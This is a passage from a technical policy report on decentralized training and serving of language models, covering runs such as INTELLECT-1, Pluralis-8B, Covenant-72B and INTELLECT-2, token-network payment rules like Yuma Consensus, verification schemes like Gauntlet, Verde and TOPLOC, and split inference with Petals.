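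INTELLECT-1 was unremarkable for its size. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing gives 25%. Two of Meta's first LLaMA models, trained in a data center on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1% (7 billion parameters) and 46.9% (13 billion). INTELLECT-1 scored 72.3% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a short text, and both LLaMA models scored higher. The training texts differed, so these scores don't isolate the effect of decentralization. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model from the same period that took a similar amount of compute to train. If that comparison is fair, spreading the run over three continents did little to reduce the model's quality.

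A later chat version scored 38.6% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, up from 8.1% for the earlier version. But Prime Intellect made it partly with outputs from Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so some of that improvement came from a model trained in a very large data center.

Nous Research also approved the participants for Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that Consilience was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. That would have taken about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly five times as much as INTELLECT-1. Nous used its DeMo optimizer, which exchanges compressed updates after every step instead of letting nodes train alone for many steps.

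Consilience did worse than INTELLECT-1 on all seven benchmarks that Lidin and colleagues ran, and its 24.2% on MMLU is no better than guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair because they tested a saved copy from a run they described as still in progress, and models tend to improve near the end of training, when developers lower the learning rate. Consilience also competes with their own model. Even so, a rule based on FLOP would have ranked Consilience well above INTELLECT-1, although Consilience was weaker at that point.

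### Pluralis-8B and consumer graphics cards

Pluralis Research had already trained two models by splitting their layers across machines, so no machine had to hold a whole model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes Pluralis's public run of 2025, which trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model. In that run, machines holding the same layers had to wait to exchange gradients before every update. Pluralis came to regard this constant waiting as a bigger obstacle than the size of the messages.

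For its next model, Pluralis-8B, the company removed the wait by exchanging weights in the background, as in Streaming DiLoCo. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that machines with the same layers trained independently and averaged a random 5% of their weights every 20 steps. Each machine kept training during the exchange, then added the difference between the average and its own starting value to its current weight. For example, if a weight was 2.00 when the exchange began, the average was 2.04, and the machine had meanwhile moved its own copy to 2.01, it added 0.04 and continued from 2.05. This preserved what the machine had learned during the exchange.

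The training run for Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion parameters, lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026. It used 500 billion tokens and 3.08 × 10²² FLOP, about half as much compute as INTELLECT-1. Outside contributors supplied 330 nodes in total, about 60 of which took part at any one time. Pluralis admitted only consumer and workstation graphics cards and one comparable data-center model, the L40S. Two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, made up 55% of the nodes.

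The cards were mostly consumer products, but many of the nodes were presumably servers, perhaps rented ones. The median node had a download speed of 703 megabits per second and 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which very few home computers come close to. A typical household would also have struggled to meet the minimum download speed of 200 megabits per second, which Pluralis set because exchanges had failed more often at 50 and 100 than at 200 in tests before the run.

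Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times, but the network still processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Per unit of available computing power, this was 63% of the throughput Avraham and colleagues measured for H100 chips in a data center. The training loss stayed close to that of a centralized run. In experiments with a smaller model, quality suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed the averaging, and it recovered once the system removed the failing machines.

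Anyone with suitable hardware could apply to join the run, which Avraham and colleagues call permissionless, but each node had to go through the Authorizer, a service that Pluralis operated. The Authorizer checked the node's hardware and software, assigned it to a group of layers and issued a credential that expired unless renewed. Pluralis could change the entry requirements during the run and could expel a node by declining to renew its credential. It also limited the run to 60 outside nodes. Of 612 applicants, counted by internet address, 404 never got in, and most rejected requests arrived when the run was full.

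Pluralis's own machines were essential too. The company ran the first 5,000 of 60,000 training steps alone. After that, it kept 44 nodes of its own in the run, including every node that held any of the first six or last six of the model's 32 layers. Without those nodes, no text could have passed through the model, so Pluralis could have stopped the training at any time.

Pluralis presents the system as one in which "no single party ever possesses the full weights". This was true of the contributors, but Pluralis itself could evidently have assembled a complete copy. It had machines in all seven groups of layers, and its services saved the state of the model to cloud storage every 500 steps. Pluralis would have been the obvious company for a regulator to approach to obtain the weights or end the run.

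### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is the largest of these models. The start-up Covenant AI trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in cryptocurrency. The model has 72 billion parameters, so its training took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. Participants did not need approval in advance, but in each round a validator scored their updates and chose which ones to merge.

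Accounts of the run correctly mention either 70 participants or about 20, depending on whether they count the whole run or a single round. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 different identities on the blockchain in total, but the system merged at most 20 updates in any one round, and 16.9 on average. Another seven or eight participants were typically active without being chosen, ready to replace any that dropped out. The researchers consider 70 a minimum because an identity can pass from one owner to another. The true number could also be lower, since the blockchain records accounts rather than people and some owners may have held several.

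Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are among the most expensive data-center chips, although promotional accounts of decentralized training often suggest home computers working together. Lidin and colleagues use the word "commodity" for the internet connections, not the hardware. With twenty participants using eight chips each, the run used 160 B200s, about as many chips as a modest company cluster has.

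The run would have been very hard to detect from its power consumption. The figures from Sastry and colleagues imply about 1.25 kilowatts per H100 in a cluster. Even at twice that, 160 chips would draw 0.4 megawatts in total, spread over about 20 participants. But a single company could have hidden a cluster of this size just as easily, so the main reason for the difficulty is the run's small size.

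Lidin and colleagues report that the nodes, which were limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, computed for 20 minutes (30 inner steps) at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging messages. They were computing 94.5% of the time, with a model seven times the size of INTELLECT-1. The improvement came from SparseLoCo, which made the messages 146 times smaller.

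Those speeds are hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. At four bytes per parameter, the full update is 288 gigabytes, so the compressed one is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at 110 megabits per second takes more than two minutes, and downloading the updates of 16 others at 500 megabits per second takes more than eight minutes. The numbers would roughly fit if the limits applied to each of the eight chips. A participant would then have about 4 gigabits per second for downloads, which is ordinary for a data center but not for a home.

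The benchmark results are much better than those of earlier decentralized models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in tests by Lidin and colleagues, who gave the models no worked examples. This is why INTELLECT-1's MMLU score is lower here than in its own report. K2 is an open model that the LLM360 project trained in a data center. The FLOP figures are estimates calculated as 6 × N × D.

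| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | 0.6 × 10²³ | 2.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |

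Covenant-72B roughly matches Llama 2 70B with a little over half the compute. It scores higher on two of the seven tests and lower on five, mostly by small margins. This is good evidence that merging heavily compressed updates from strangers doesn't ruin a large model, but it doesn't show that decentralized training is more efficient, because Covenant AI used newer training text. Lidin and colleagues say that the comparison isn't fully controlled and that differences in data probably explain most of the gaps.

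Llama 2 also dates from July 2023, so it was more than two and a half years old when Covenant-72B appeared, and open models had improved greatly in the meantime. The conversational version of Covenant-72B solved 26.3% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions for school students. QwQ-32B, an open model from early 2025 with fewer than half as many parameters, solved 76.6% of the questions from the 2024 AIME, a competition that is harder than most of MATH. QwQ-32B had extensive training in reasoning that Covenant-72B lacked. But an open model that someone might misuse in 2026 would be a successor to QwQ-32B, and Covenant-72B is far below that level.

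### 0G's claim to an earlier and larger model

The attention Covenant-72B received prompted a rival claim from a blockchain company. In a March 2026 press release, 0G Labs (2026) announced that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025. It called the model "the largest decentralized AI model on record" and cited research with China Mobile as proof.

*DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, June 2025) describes a much smaller undertaking. The group used 160 Nvidia A800 chips in 20 identical servers. To imitate a slow network, they used software to limit the connections between servers to one gigabit per second, rather than connecting them over the internet. The paper doesn't name the owner of the servers, but nothing in it suggests that independent contributors took part.

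The training was also very short, at 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million words. Qi and colleagues don't give the total number of tokens, but they report a speed of 3,728 tokens per second. At that speed, processing the 1.1 trillion tokens Covenant AI used would have taken more than nine years.

The final loss was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for ordinary training with the same number of steps. Qi and colleagues call the difference negligible, but it corresponds to a perplexity of about 67 instead of 49. Both perplexities are typical of a model that has barely begun to learn. The paper's claimed 357-fold speedup is relative to uncompressed training on the same artificially slow network, a setup nobody would use in practice.

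DiLoCoX is a reasonable experiment on fitting a very large model into a network with slow links. It doesn't support a claim to the largest decentralized training run, because the number of parameters is a poor measure of a run's size without the number of tokens. 0G Labs announced in the same press release that it had begun retraining the model publicly and would publish the weights and benchmark results.

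### How far these runs are from the largest ones

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralized runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of xAI's Grok 4. It placed these runs between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and the upper end implies roughly 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4. The table uses this Grok 4 estimate and the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in EU law.

| Run | Completed or tested | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Share of EU threshold | Share of Grok 4 |
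|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | 0.3% | 0.005% |
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| Consilience | Tested by March 2026 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 2.9% | 0.05% |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 4.8% | 0.08% |

The last column probably overstates how close these runs come to the size of today's largest run. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, so the largest run today may well be several times bigger than Grok 4's.

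The difference in speed is even greater. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta could train at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. At that rate, it could do all the computation for Covenant-72B in less than half an hour. Epoch AI's estimate for Covenant AI's network, 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, looks too high. According to Lidin and colleagues, each participant processed 30 batches of 192 texts of 2,048 tokens each, or 11.8 million tokens, per round. With an average of 16.9 participants and rounds of just over 21 minutes, this comes to about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. The Atlanta site would then be more than 4,000 times faster, not 300 times as Epoch AI calculated.

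Industry projects usually don't report their total spending on computation and communication, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field. The survey recommends comparing the full cost in dollars with that of a data center. Until developers do so, it is hard to say whether decentralized runs are small because the method is expensive or because few people have wanted to pay for them.

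### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

All of these runs were for pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text and every machine's updates must be merged. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at problems, requires far less coordination. Prime Intellect used it in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, starting from QwQ-32B.

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a division of labor between a trusted cluster, which changed the weights, and contributors' machines, which only wrote answers to problems in mathematics and programming. One step went as follows:

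1. The cluster published the latest weights, a file of 62 gigabytes, through a set of relay servers. It took 14 minutes on average to reach all the contributors.
2. The contributors' machines generated 16 answers to each of 256 problems, 4,096 in all, and scored them automatically.
3. Validators checked a sample of the answers for signs of cheating, usually within a minute.
4. The cluster trained on the accepted answers and published new weights.

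Large files travel in only one direction here, and contributors never have to communicate with or wait for each other. A slow machine just produces fewer answers. Checking is also quick, because a validator can process a finished answer up to 100 times faster than a machine can write it.

The steps also overlap. While the cluster trains on one batch, the contributors are already writing the next with slightly older weights. Jaghouar and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that weights up to four steps old gave the same improvement as current ones. An older version of the model can still produce correct solutions that are worth learning from. In the main run with shorter answers, a new batch was ready about 22 minutes after the weights had arrived, and the cluster needed about as long for its own part, so its chips were rarely idle.

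The contributors did about 4.5 times as much computation as the cluster. One reason is that they had to generate more answers whenever the system discarded a problem. It did this when all 16 answers to a problem received the same score, because the model can't learn from identical scores which answers are better. Epoch AI puts the number of participating nodes at over 800, many more than in any of the pre-training runs.

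Prime Intellect controlled both the cluster that updated the weights and the program that assigned tasks. Reinforcement learning therefore moves most of the compute to scattered machines but leaves a central point that a regulator could look for. That point could be quite small, since it needs less than a fifth of the total compute.

As a demonstration of the method, INTELLECT-2 worked. As a model, it hardly improved on its starting point, even by its developers' own measurements:

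| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

An AIME year has only 30 problems, so the largest gain in the table, 2.2 points, is less than one problem. The model also did not learn to keep its reasoning to a requested length, which was one of the goals. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to QwQ-32B's extensive earlier reinforcement learning, which left little room for improvement. This is plausible, so the run leaves open whether training on contributors' machines could substantially improve a model's abilities.

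Prime Intellect had shown how to do reinforcement learning over the internet, but it trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, centrally. INTELLECT-3 involved more fine-tuning and reinforcement learning than INTELLECT-2, and Epoch AI expects the experience to help with larger decentralized runs in the future.

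## How token networks pay strangers and check their work

A token network that lets anyone join has to determine which anonymous participants to pay. Checking their training by repeating all of it would double the cost of a run, so these networks need tests that cost far less than the training.

### How Bittensor divides the money

Bittensor, the network behind Covenant-72B, keeps its accounts on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers copy and update together. Its currency is TAO. According to the *Emissions* page of its documentation, the network issues new TAO at a base rate of one every 12 seconds, and this rate halves at set points as the total approaches a cap of 21 million.

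Bittensor consists of subnets, each a marketplace for one kind of work, such as training a model, answering prompts or storing files. A subnet's creator owns it and writes the rules for the work and the scoring. Miners do the work, and validators score it. Validators lock TAO in the network as stake, and other holders can add to a validator's stake in return for part of its earnings. Every 360 blocks, or 72 minutes, the network pays out what the subnet has accumulated: 18% to the owner, 41% to the miners, and 41% to the validators and their backers.

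Until February 2025, Bittensor's 64 largest validators decided how much new TAO each subnet received. Since then, each subnet has paid participants in its own token, and Bittensor has divided new TAO among the subnets according to the smoothed market prices of these tokens.

The owner's rules strongly influence how miners behave. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib et al., 2025) describes an earlier Bittensor subnet on which every miner trained a complete model and the miner with the best model took the whole reward. This encouraged miners to hoard their models. IOTA, the replacement, splits one model among the miners and pays each for part of the training.

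### From scores to payments

Validators can disagree honestly about the quality of a miner's work, and a dishonest validator may favor miners it owns. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* sets out the rule that turns their scores into payments. If Sᵢ is validator i's share of the subnet's stake and Wᵢⱼ is the score it gives miner j, then

Cⱼ = the highest score w for which validators with at least half the stake gave miner j a score of w or more

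Rⱼ = Σᵢ Sᵢ × min(Wᵢⱼ, Cⱼ)

Mⱼ = Rⱼ / Σₖ Rₖ

Cⱼ is the stake-weighted median score, and any part of a score above it doesn't count. The cutoff is set at half the stake by default, and only Bittensor's root governance, which sets network-wide rules, can change that fraction. Mⱼ is the miner's share of the 41% that goes to miners.

Suppose three validators score two miners, and validator C secretly owns miner Y.

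| | Share of stake | Score for X | Score for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator A | 40% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Validator B | 35% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Validator C | 25% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Highest score that counts | | 0.6 | 0.4 |

C's 0.9 for its own miner counts as only 0.4, and A's 0.7 for X counts as 0.6. This gives R = 0.475 for X and 0.36 for Y, so Y receives 43% of the miners' money. Y would have received 48.5% without the limit, and 31% if C had given the same scores as A. The rule removes only part of the advantage because it cuts scores that are too high but leaves C's unfairly low score for X in place.

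If C held 60% of the stake, with A and B sharing the rest in the same proportion as before, C would set both medians and Y would receive 87%. Bittensor's documentation acknowledges that the network's guarantees assume honest participants hold most of the stake. Even with 70% of the stake, honest participants in Bittensor's simulations can keep that share only if honest miners provide at least about 75% of the value.

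Validators earn more when they give high scores to miners that other validators, weighted by stake, also rate highly, and they lose some earnings when they overrate a miner. This discourages favoritism, but it pays validators for agreeing with one another, whether or not they are right.

### Who holds the stake

*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) is the most detailed study of how Bittensor's stake is distributed. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralized AI company. They analyzed daily records from all 64 subnets between March 2023 and 12 February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets, the accounts that hold tokens. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake, enough to decide who gets paid.

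The 90% figure overstates how concentrated scoring power was, because most of the wallets belonged to miners, who don't score anyone. Among validators alone, the top 1% held a median of 66%. Lui and Sun also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, competition authorities' measure of market concentration. It is the sum of the squared shares, so ten equal holders would give 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. The median for validators was 0.06, equivalent to about 17 equal holders and well below the usual level for a concentrated market. Both results can be true if a subnet has a dozen or two large validators and hundreds of tiny ones. One person may also own several wallets, which would make the real concentration higher.

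Rewards were more widely spread, with a median of 24% going to the top 1% of wallets. Among miners, rewards correlated much more strongly with stake (0.5 to 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match) than with the network's "trust" score (0.1 to 0.3). Lui and Sun conclude that Bittensor rewards wealth more than quality, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The payment formula doesn't include a miner's own stake, so the correlation with stake may arise partly because high-earning miners keep their earnings as stake. "Trust" is also a poor measure of quality, since it is the fraction of a miner's total score that remains after the median rule cuts the excess.

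Lui and Sun propose ignoring any stake above the 88th percentile, which in their data would raise the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But a large holder could get around the cap by splitting the stake among many wallets, and this would be hard to prevent on a network that doesn't require names. Their data also end the day before Bittensor introduced subnet tokens, so the distribution may have changed considerably since.

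### How Gauntlet scores a training update

Yuma Consensus combines validators' scores, but each subnet needs its own way of producing them. For Covenant-72B this was Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, first used to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters called Templar-1B. A round goes as follows:

1. Each participant trains on its own assigned portion of the text and uploads its pseudo-gradient to cloud storage during a short window. The validator ignores anything that arrives early or late.
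2. The validator runs quick checks on many participants. It looks at whether the upload is there and in the right format, and compares a few of the participant's weights with its own to see whether their copies of the model still match.
3. It picks a few participants at random and tests how much each one's update improves the model.
4. It updates their ratings and publishes the list of updates to merge.
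5. All participants download those updates and apply them, so that they start the next round with the same model.

The test in step 3 uses the equation

LossScore = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

where L is the model's average prediction error on a small sample of text, θ stands for the current weights, Δ for the participant's pseudo-gradient and β for a small step size. If the error is 2.500 before the validator applies the update and 2.496 after, the score is 0.004. A harmful update usually makes the error rise and gets a negative score.

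This test takes little compute because it needs only forward passes. In Covenant-72B, each participant trained on about 11.8 million tokens per round, at 6 × N FLOP per token. Lidin and colleagues don't give the sample size for the test in that run. If a validator measured the error before and after the update, each time on two samples totaling 100,000 tokens, the test would take 2 × 2 × N × 100,000 FLOP, or about 0.6% of the compute the participant used for training that round.

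The two samples help catch copying. Participants can see each other's updates, so one could submit a copy of someone else's. The validator therefore measures how much each update improves the model on the text assigned to that participant and on other text. An update trained on the assigned text should usually improve the model more on that text, while a copied update should show no consistent difference between the two. The validator keeps a running average for each participant, counting +1 when the model improves more on the assigned text and −1 when it improves more on the other text, so a copier's average tends toward zero. Each time a participant fails the quick checks in step 2, its average falls by a quarter, so five failures in a row reduce it by 76%.

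LossScores vary a lot from one round to the next, but within a round the better contributors usually score higher. The validator therefore ranks contributors by score and feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. The final score is the OpenSkill rating multiplied by the running average, so a copier with a high rating still gets a final score near zero.

The validator calculates payments by subtracting the lowest final score from all the others and squaring the results. A participant 4 points above the minimum gets 16 shares, while two participants who are each 2 points above it get 8 in total. Lidin and colleagues chose squaring so that someone with ten chips would combine them into one strong participant instead of registering ten weak ones. The rule probably makes the run easier to manage, but it also favors a few well-equipped participants over many volunteers.

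In Templar-1B, the validator tested five participants per round and merged updates from the 15 with the best scores. Covenant-72B usually had spare participants but merged fewer updates on average than its maximum of 20, so the validator must often have rejected updates when it had room for more. Lidin and colleagues mention low quality and suspected copying as reasons but don't say how common each was.

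Templar-1B performed about as well as a model the researchers trained conventionally for the same number of steps. Both models scored 51.0% on HellaSwag. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Templar-1B scored 59.2% and the conventional model scored 58.9%. Templar-1B's training error fell faster in the first half of the run, which the researchers attribute partly to participants processing more text than the default to earn more.

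### Harmful updates that pass the test

Scaling the updates protects against the crudest form of sabotage, sending an oversized update. In the earlier example of plain averaging, one node's −8 outweighed the seven other nodes' updates of 0.08 each. Covenant-72B scaled each participant's update relative to the median size. With this scaling, the −8 would count as −0.08 and the average would be 0.06, a little low but in the right direction.

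Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious updates may go undetected and that a participant can do damage before its score falls. They report that giving every update the same size greatly reduced the effect of bad participants in Templar-1B, but they don't publish measurements. Their simulations covered a participant that had fallen behind and one that processed extra text, neither of which was trying to harm the model. Stricter defenses exist for distributed training, but Lidin and colleagues say many of them slow training or add a lot of computation.

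LossScore also measures only average error on a small sample of text. An update could lower that average and still change how the model responds to inputs that are rare in the sample. Covenant-72B's good benchmark results are therefore weak evidence that nobody tampered with it, and anyone who wants to rely on the model would have to test the finished weights.

### Recomputing only the disputed step

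Gauntlet judges the result of the work and lets participants choose how to produce it, while Verde checks whether they followed exact instructions. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people at the start-up Gensyn, proposes giving the same job to two or more providers and accepting the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee with very little computing power finds out who is wrong.

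Suppose a job takes 8,000 training steps and each provider has saved the state of the model at 20 evenly spaced points. For each point, the providers send the referee a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the data changes. The referee finds the first pair of hashes that differs, which narrows the dispute to 400 steps. The providers repeat those steps with 20 new save points, which narrows the dispute to 20 steps, and then repeat those one at a time to find the step where they first disagree. In total, they repeat 420 steps, about 5% of the job. They then compare hashes within the disputed step to find the first operation on which they disagree, such as a single matrix multiplication. The referee can perform that operation itself with about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

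This only works if two honest providers always get identical results, which ordinary software doesn't guarantee. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add numbers in different orders. Gensyn wrote a software library that fixes the order but makes the work slower. Training a model with 1 billion parameters took 67% longer on an Nvidia A100 chip, and fine-tuning one with 8 billion took 126% longer. On an older chip with less memory, training the smaller model took 374% longer.

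With two providers, the total cost is then about 3.3 times that of an ordinary run for the smaller model on an A100, and 4.5 times for fine-tuning the larger one. The difference would probably be greater in practice, because the library supports only 32-bit numbers, while developers usually train large models at lower precision, which is faster. The library also works on only one chip per provider, while each participant in Covenant-72B had at least eight.

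Verde guarantees the correct result if at least one provider is honest. If all of them submit the same false result, there is no dispute, so the referee never checks it. A network would therefore need some assurance that the providers assigned to a job don't belong to the same person, which is hard to get when accounts are anonymous.

### Fingerprints of a model's calculations

An inference provider can save money by secretly running a smaller model than the one a customer paid for. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect this, which Prime Intellect later used in training INTELLECT-2. The provider records a fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate values it calculates while producing an answer. The checker then runs the finished text through the expected model and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprint.

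Different chips round differently here too, so TOPLOC accepts small discrepancies. It records only the 128 largest values in the last layer, once for every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values least. It packs them into 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space all the activations would need. The checker rejects the text if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size, or if the remaining values differ too much in their finer digits.

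| What Ong and colleagues compared | Values with a different exponent, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model on different graphics cards | At most 20 |
| Same model with different software for one type of calculation | At most 28 |
| Same model with hidden instructions added to the prompt | At least 67 |
| Different models | At least 125 |

The method made no errors in these tests. Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after looking at the error data, so the tests don't independently confirm the error rate. But the wide gap between 28 and 67 suggests the rate would be low in similar conditions. For a 13-billion-parameter model, making the fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token and checking took 81 milliseconds.

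TOPLOC has more difficulty detecting small changes. It can barely distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit calculations, and it may miss slight fine-tuning or a minor change to the prompt. That matters for safety because a modified model could behave differently while producing activations close to the original's. TOPLOC also can't detect when a provider generates text with a cheaper model, then runs that text through the right model to produce the fingerprint. In INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues added separate checks on how words were selected during generation and on the data.

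A network can reduce the cost further by checking a random sample of answers and fining providers who cheat. Suppose it checks one answer in ten and a false answer saves the provider $1. A cheating provider then gains $1 nine times in ten and pays the fine once in ten, so cheating loses money on average only if the fine exceeds $9. A permissionless network can collect a fine only if the provider has left a deposit or is owed payment. Banning an account doesn't keep the provider out, because they can return under another one.

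### Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

A cryptographic proof lets a provider show that it ran a program correctly, without anyone repeating the work or trusting a second provider. The guarantee is very strong, but Arun and colleagues say that producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. At that rate, proving all of Covenant-72B's training would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, several times Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. Arun and colleagues also cite a time of about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small neural network, so proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

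Proving inference is also far too slow. According to Ong and colleagues, the proof for one inference computation with a 13-billion-parameter model takes roughly 15 minutes. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about three weeks. Most proof systems also require developers to rewrite the model using a limited set of mathematical operations, which can make its answers worse.

Secure hardware is much faster because the chip does the calculation normally. Some processors and data-center chips, including the H100, can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement identifying the software. The customer must trust the manufacturer and the chip's defenses against tampering. Researchers with physical access to the machine have broken such protections on several processors, and the owner of a node always has that access.

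### What a regulator could learn from the checks

Bittensor's blockchain publicly records which accounts took part in a run and what the network paid them, which is more than companies usually disclose about training in their own data centers. But it doesn't record who owns the accounts, and none of the checks require a name. Cloudflare, which stored the updates for Covenant-72B, may have more information about the participants than the blockchain records, because each of them needed a storage account there. Exchanges where participants sold their tokens may also have their names.

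The checks don't necessarily give a reliable count of FLOP, either. Gauntlet pays participants for improving the model, and Lidin and colleagues could only estimate that participants in Templar-1B had processed between 100 and 200 billion tokens, or 0.7 to 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP for a model of that size. The uncertainty is harmless in such a small run, but a factor of two could decide whether a larger one crosses a legal threshold. Verde would allow an exact count because it specifies every step in advance.

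None of the methods test what the trained model can do. A Gauntlet score rises when the model gets better at predicting its training text, so if that text includes instructions for making a weapon, learning them raises the score. A subnet owner could add a test for dangerous abilities to the scoring rules and have validators reject updates that fail it. The test would last only as long as the owner kept it in the rules and validators with most of the stake applied it.

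## Networks that serve models from many owners' machines

Once a model's weights are public, a network can pay strangers to run it as well as to train it. How well this works depends mainly on whether one machine can hold the whole model.

Existing networks use three designs. Rental marketplaces, such as Vast.ai and Akash, rent out whole machines, and the customer chooses the model, installs the software and decides who else may use it. Serving networks, such as Chutes on Bittensor, sell a model's answers. Each node runs a complete model, and the network sends it customers' requests. Split networks, such as Petals, divide one model among many nodes, so each runs only a few layers.

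Renting is the simplest way to run a large open model without owning the hardware. BitTorrent (2026) put the hourly price of an H100 on specialized clouds at $2.35 in March 2026, up from $1.70 five months earlier, though it was launching a rival network for idle chips and so had a reason to stress the increase. At that price, eight H100s cost about $19 an hour. Their combined 640 gigabytes of memory can hold a version of DeepSeek-R1 compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which needs about 336 gigabytes. The company that rents them out knows who paid and how long the rental lasted, but not necessarily which model the customer ran.

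Some networks, such as Acurast, pay people for the use of their smartphones. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes 4 gigabytes, about as much as many phones can spare, so phones suit only small models. A network's capacity depends more on how many phones are active at any one time than on how many are registered, because registered phones may have been switched off, broken or sold.

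### Petals and the cost of splitting a model

Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) designed *Petals* so that researchers with ordinary graphics cards could use BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, BLOOM takes 352 gigabytes and would need a chain of 44 cards with 8 gigabytes each. Storing the weights at 8 bits shortened the chain to 22 cards and hardly changed the average benchmark score (70.3%, compared with 70.1% at 16 bits).

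Petals produces each token as follows:

1. The user's computer converts the latest token into a list of numbers and sends it to a server that holds the first layers.
2. That server runs its layers and passes the result to the server with the next ones, and so on down the chain.
3. The last server returns its result, and the user's computer picks the next token from it.
4. The new token goes through the whole chain in the same way.

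The model can't start on a token until it has generated the one before. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) explains that this makes inference different from training, where a chain of machines can stay busy by working on several batches at once. If 20 machines each hold part of a model, a 500-token text can pass through them as one block during training, in 20 stages forward and 20 back. Generating 500 tokens takes 500 trips through the chain, or 10,000 stages.

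The time for one token is roughly

T = C + S × d

where C is the total computing time, S the number of machines in the chain and d the network delay for each. Suppose 20 home computers share a model, each hop takes 40 milliseconds and the computation takes 0.1 seconds in total. A token then takes 0.1 + 20 × 0.04 = 0.9 seconds, and a 500-token answer takes seven and a half minutes. If two larger machines did the same computation in the same time, a token would take 0.18 seconds and the answer a minute and a half.

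Most of the delay between the 20 home computers comes from distance and from the network equipment between them, so faster chips or more bandwidth would help little. The computers would need 0.8 seconds per token even if the computation were instant. In a model as wide as GPT-3, each machine passes on about 24 kilobytes per token, which takes 2 milliseconds to send at 100 megabits per second.

Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues measured this effect in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023) by adding an artificial delay to connections of 100 megabits per second. The last column of the table is calculated from the speeds they measured.

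| Model and servers | Tokens per second, round trip under 5 ms | Tokens per second, round trip of 100 ms | Added time per token for each server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, 3 servers | 2.29 | 1.57 | 67 ms |
| BLOOM, 3 servers | 1.66 | 1.23 | 70 ms |
| BLOOM, 12 servers | 1.24 | 0.57 | 79 ms |

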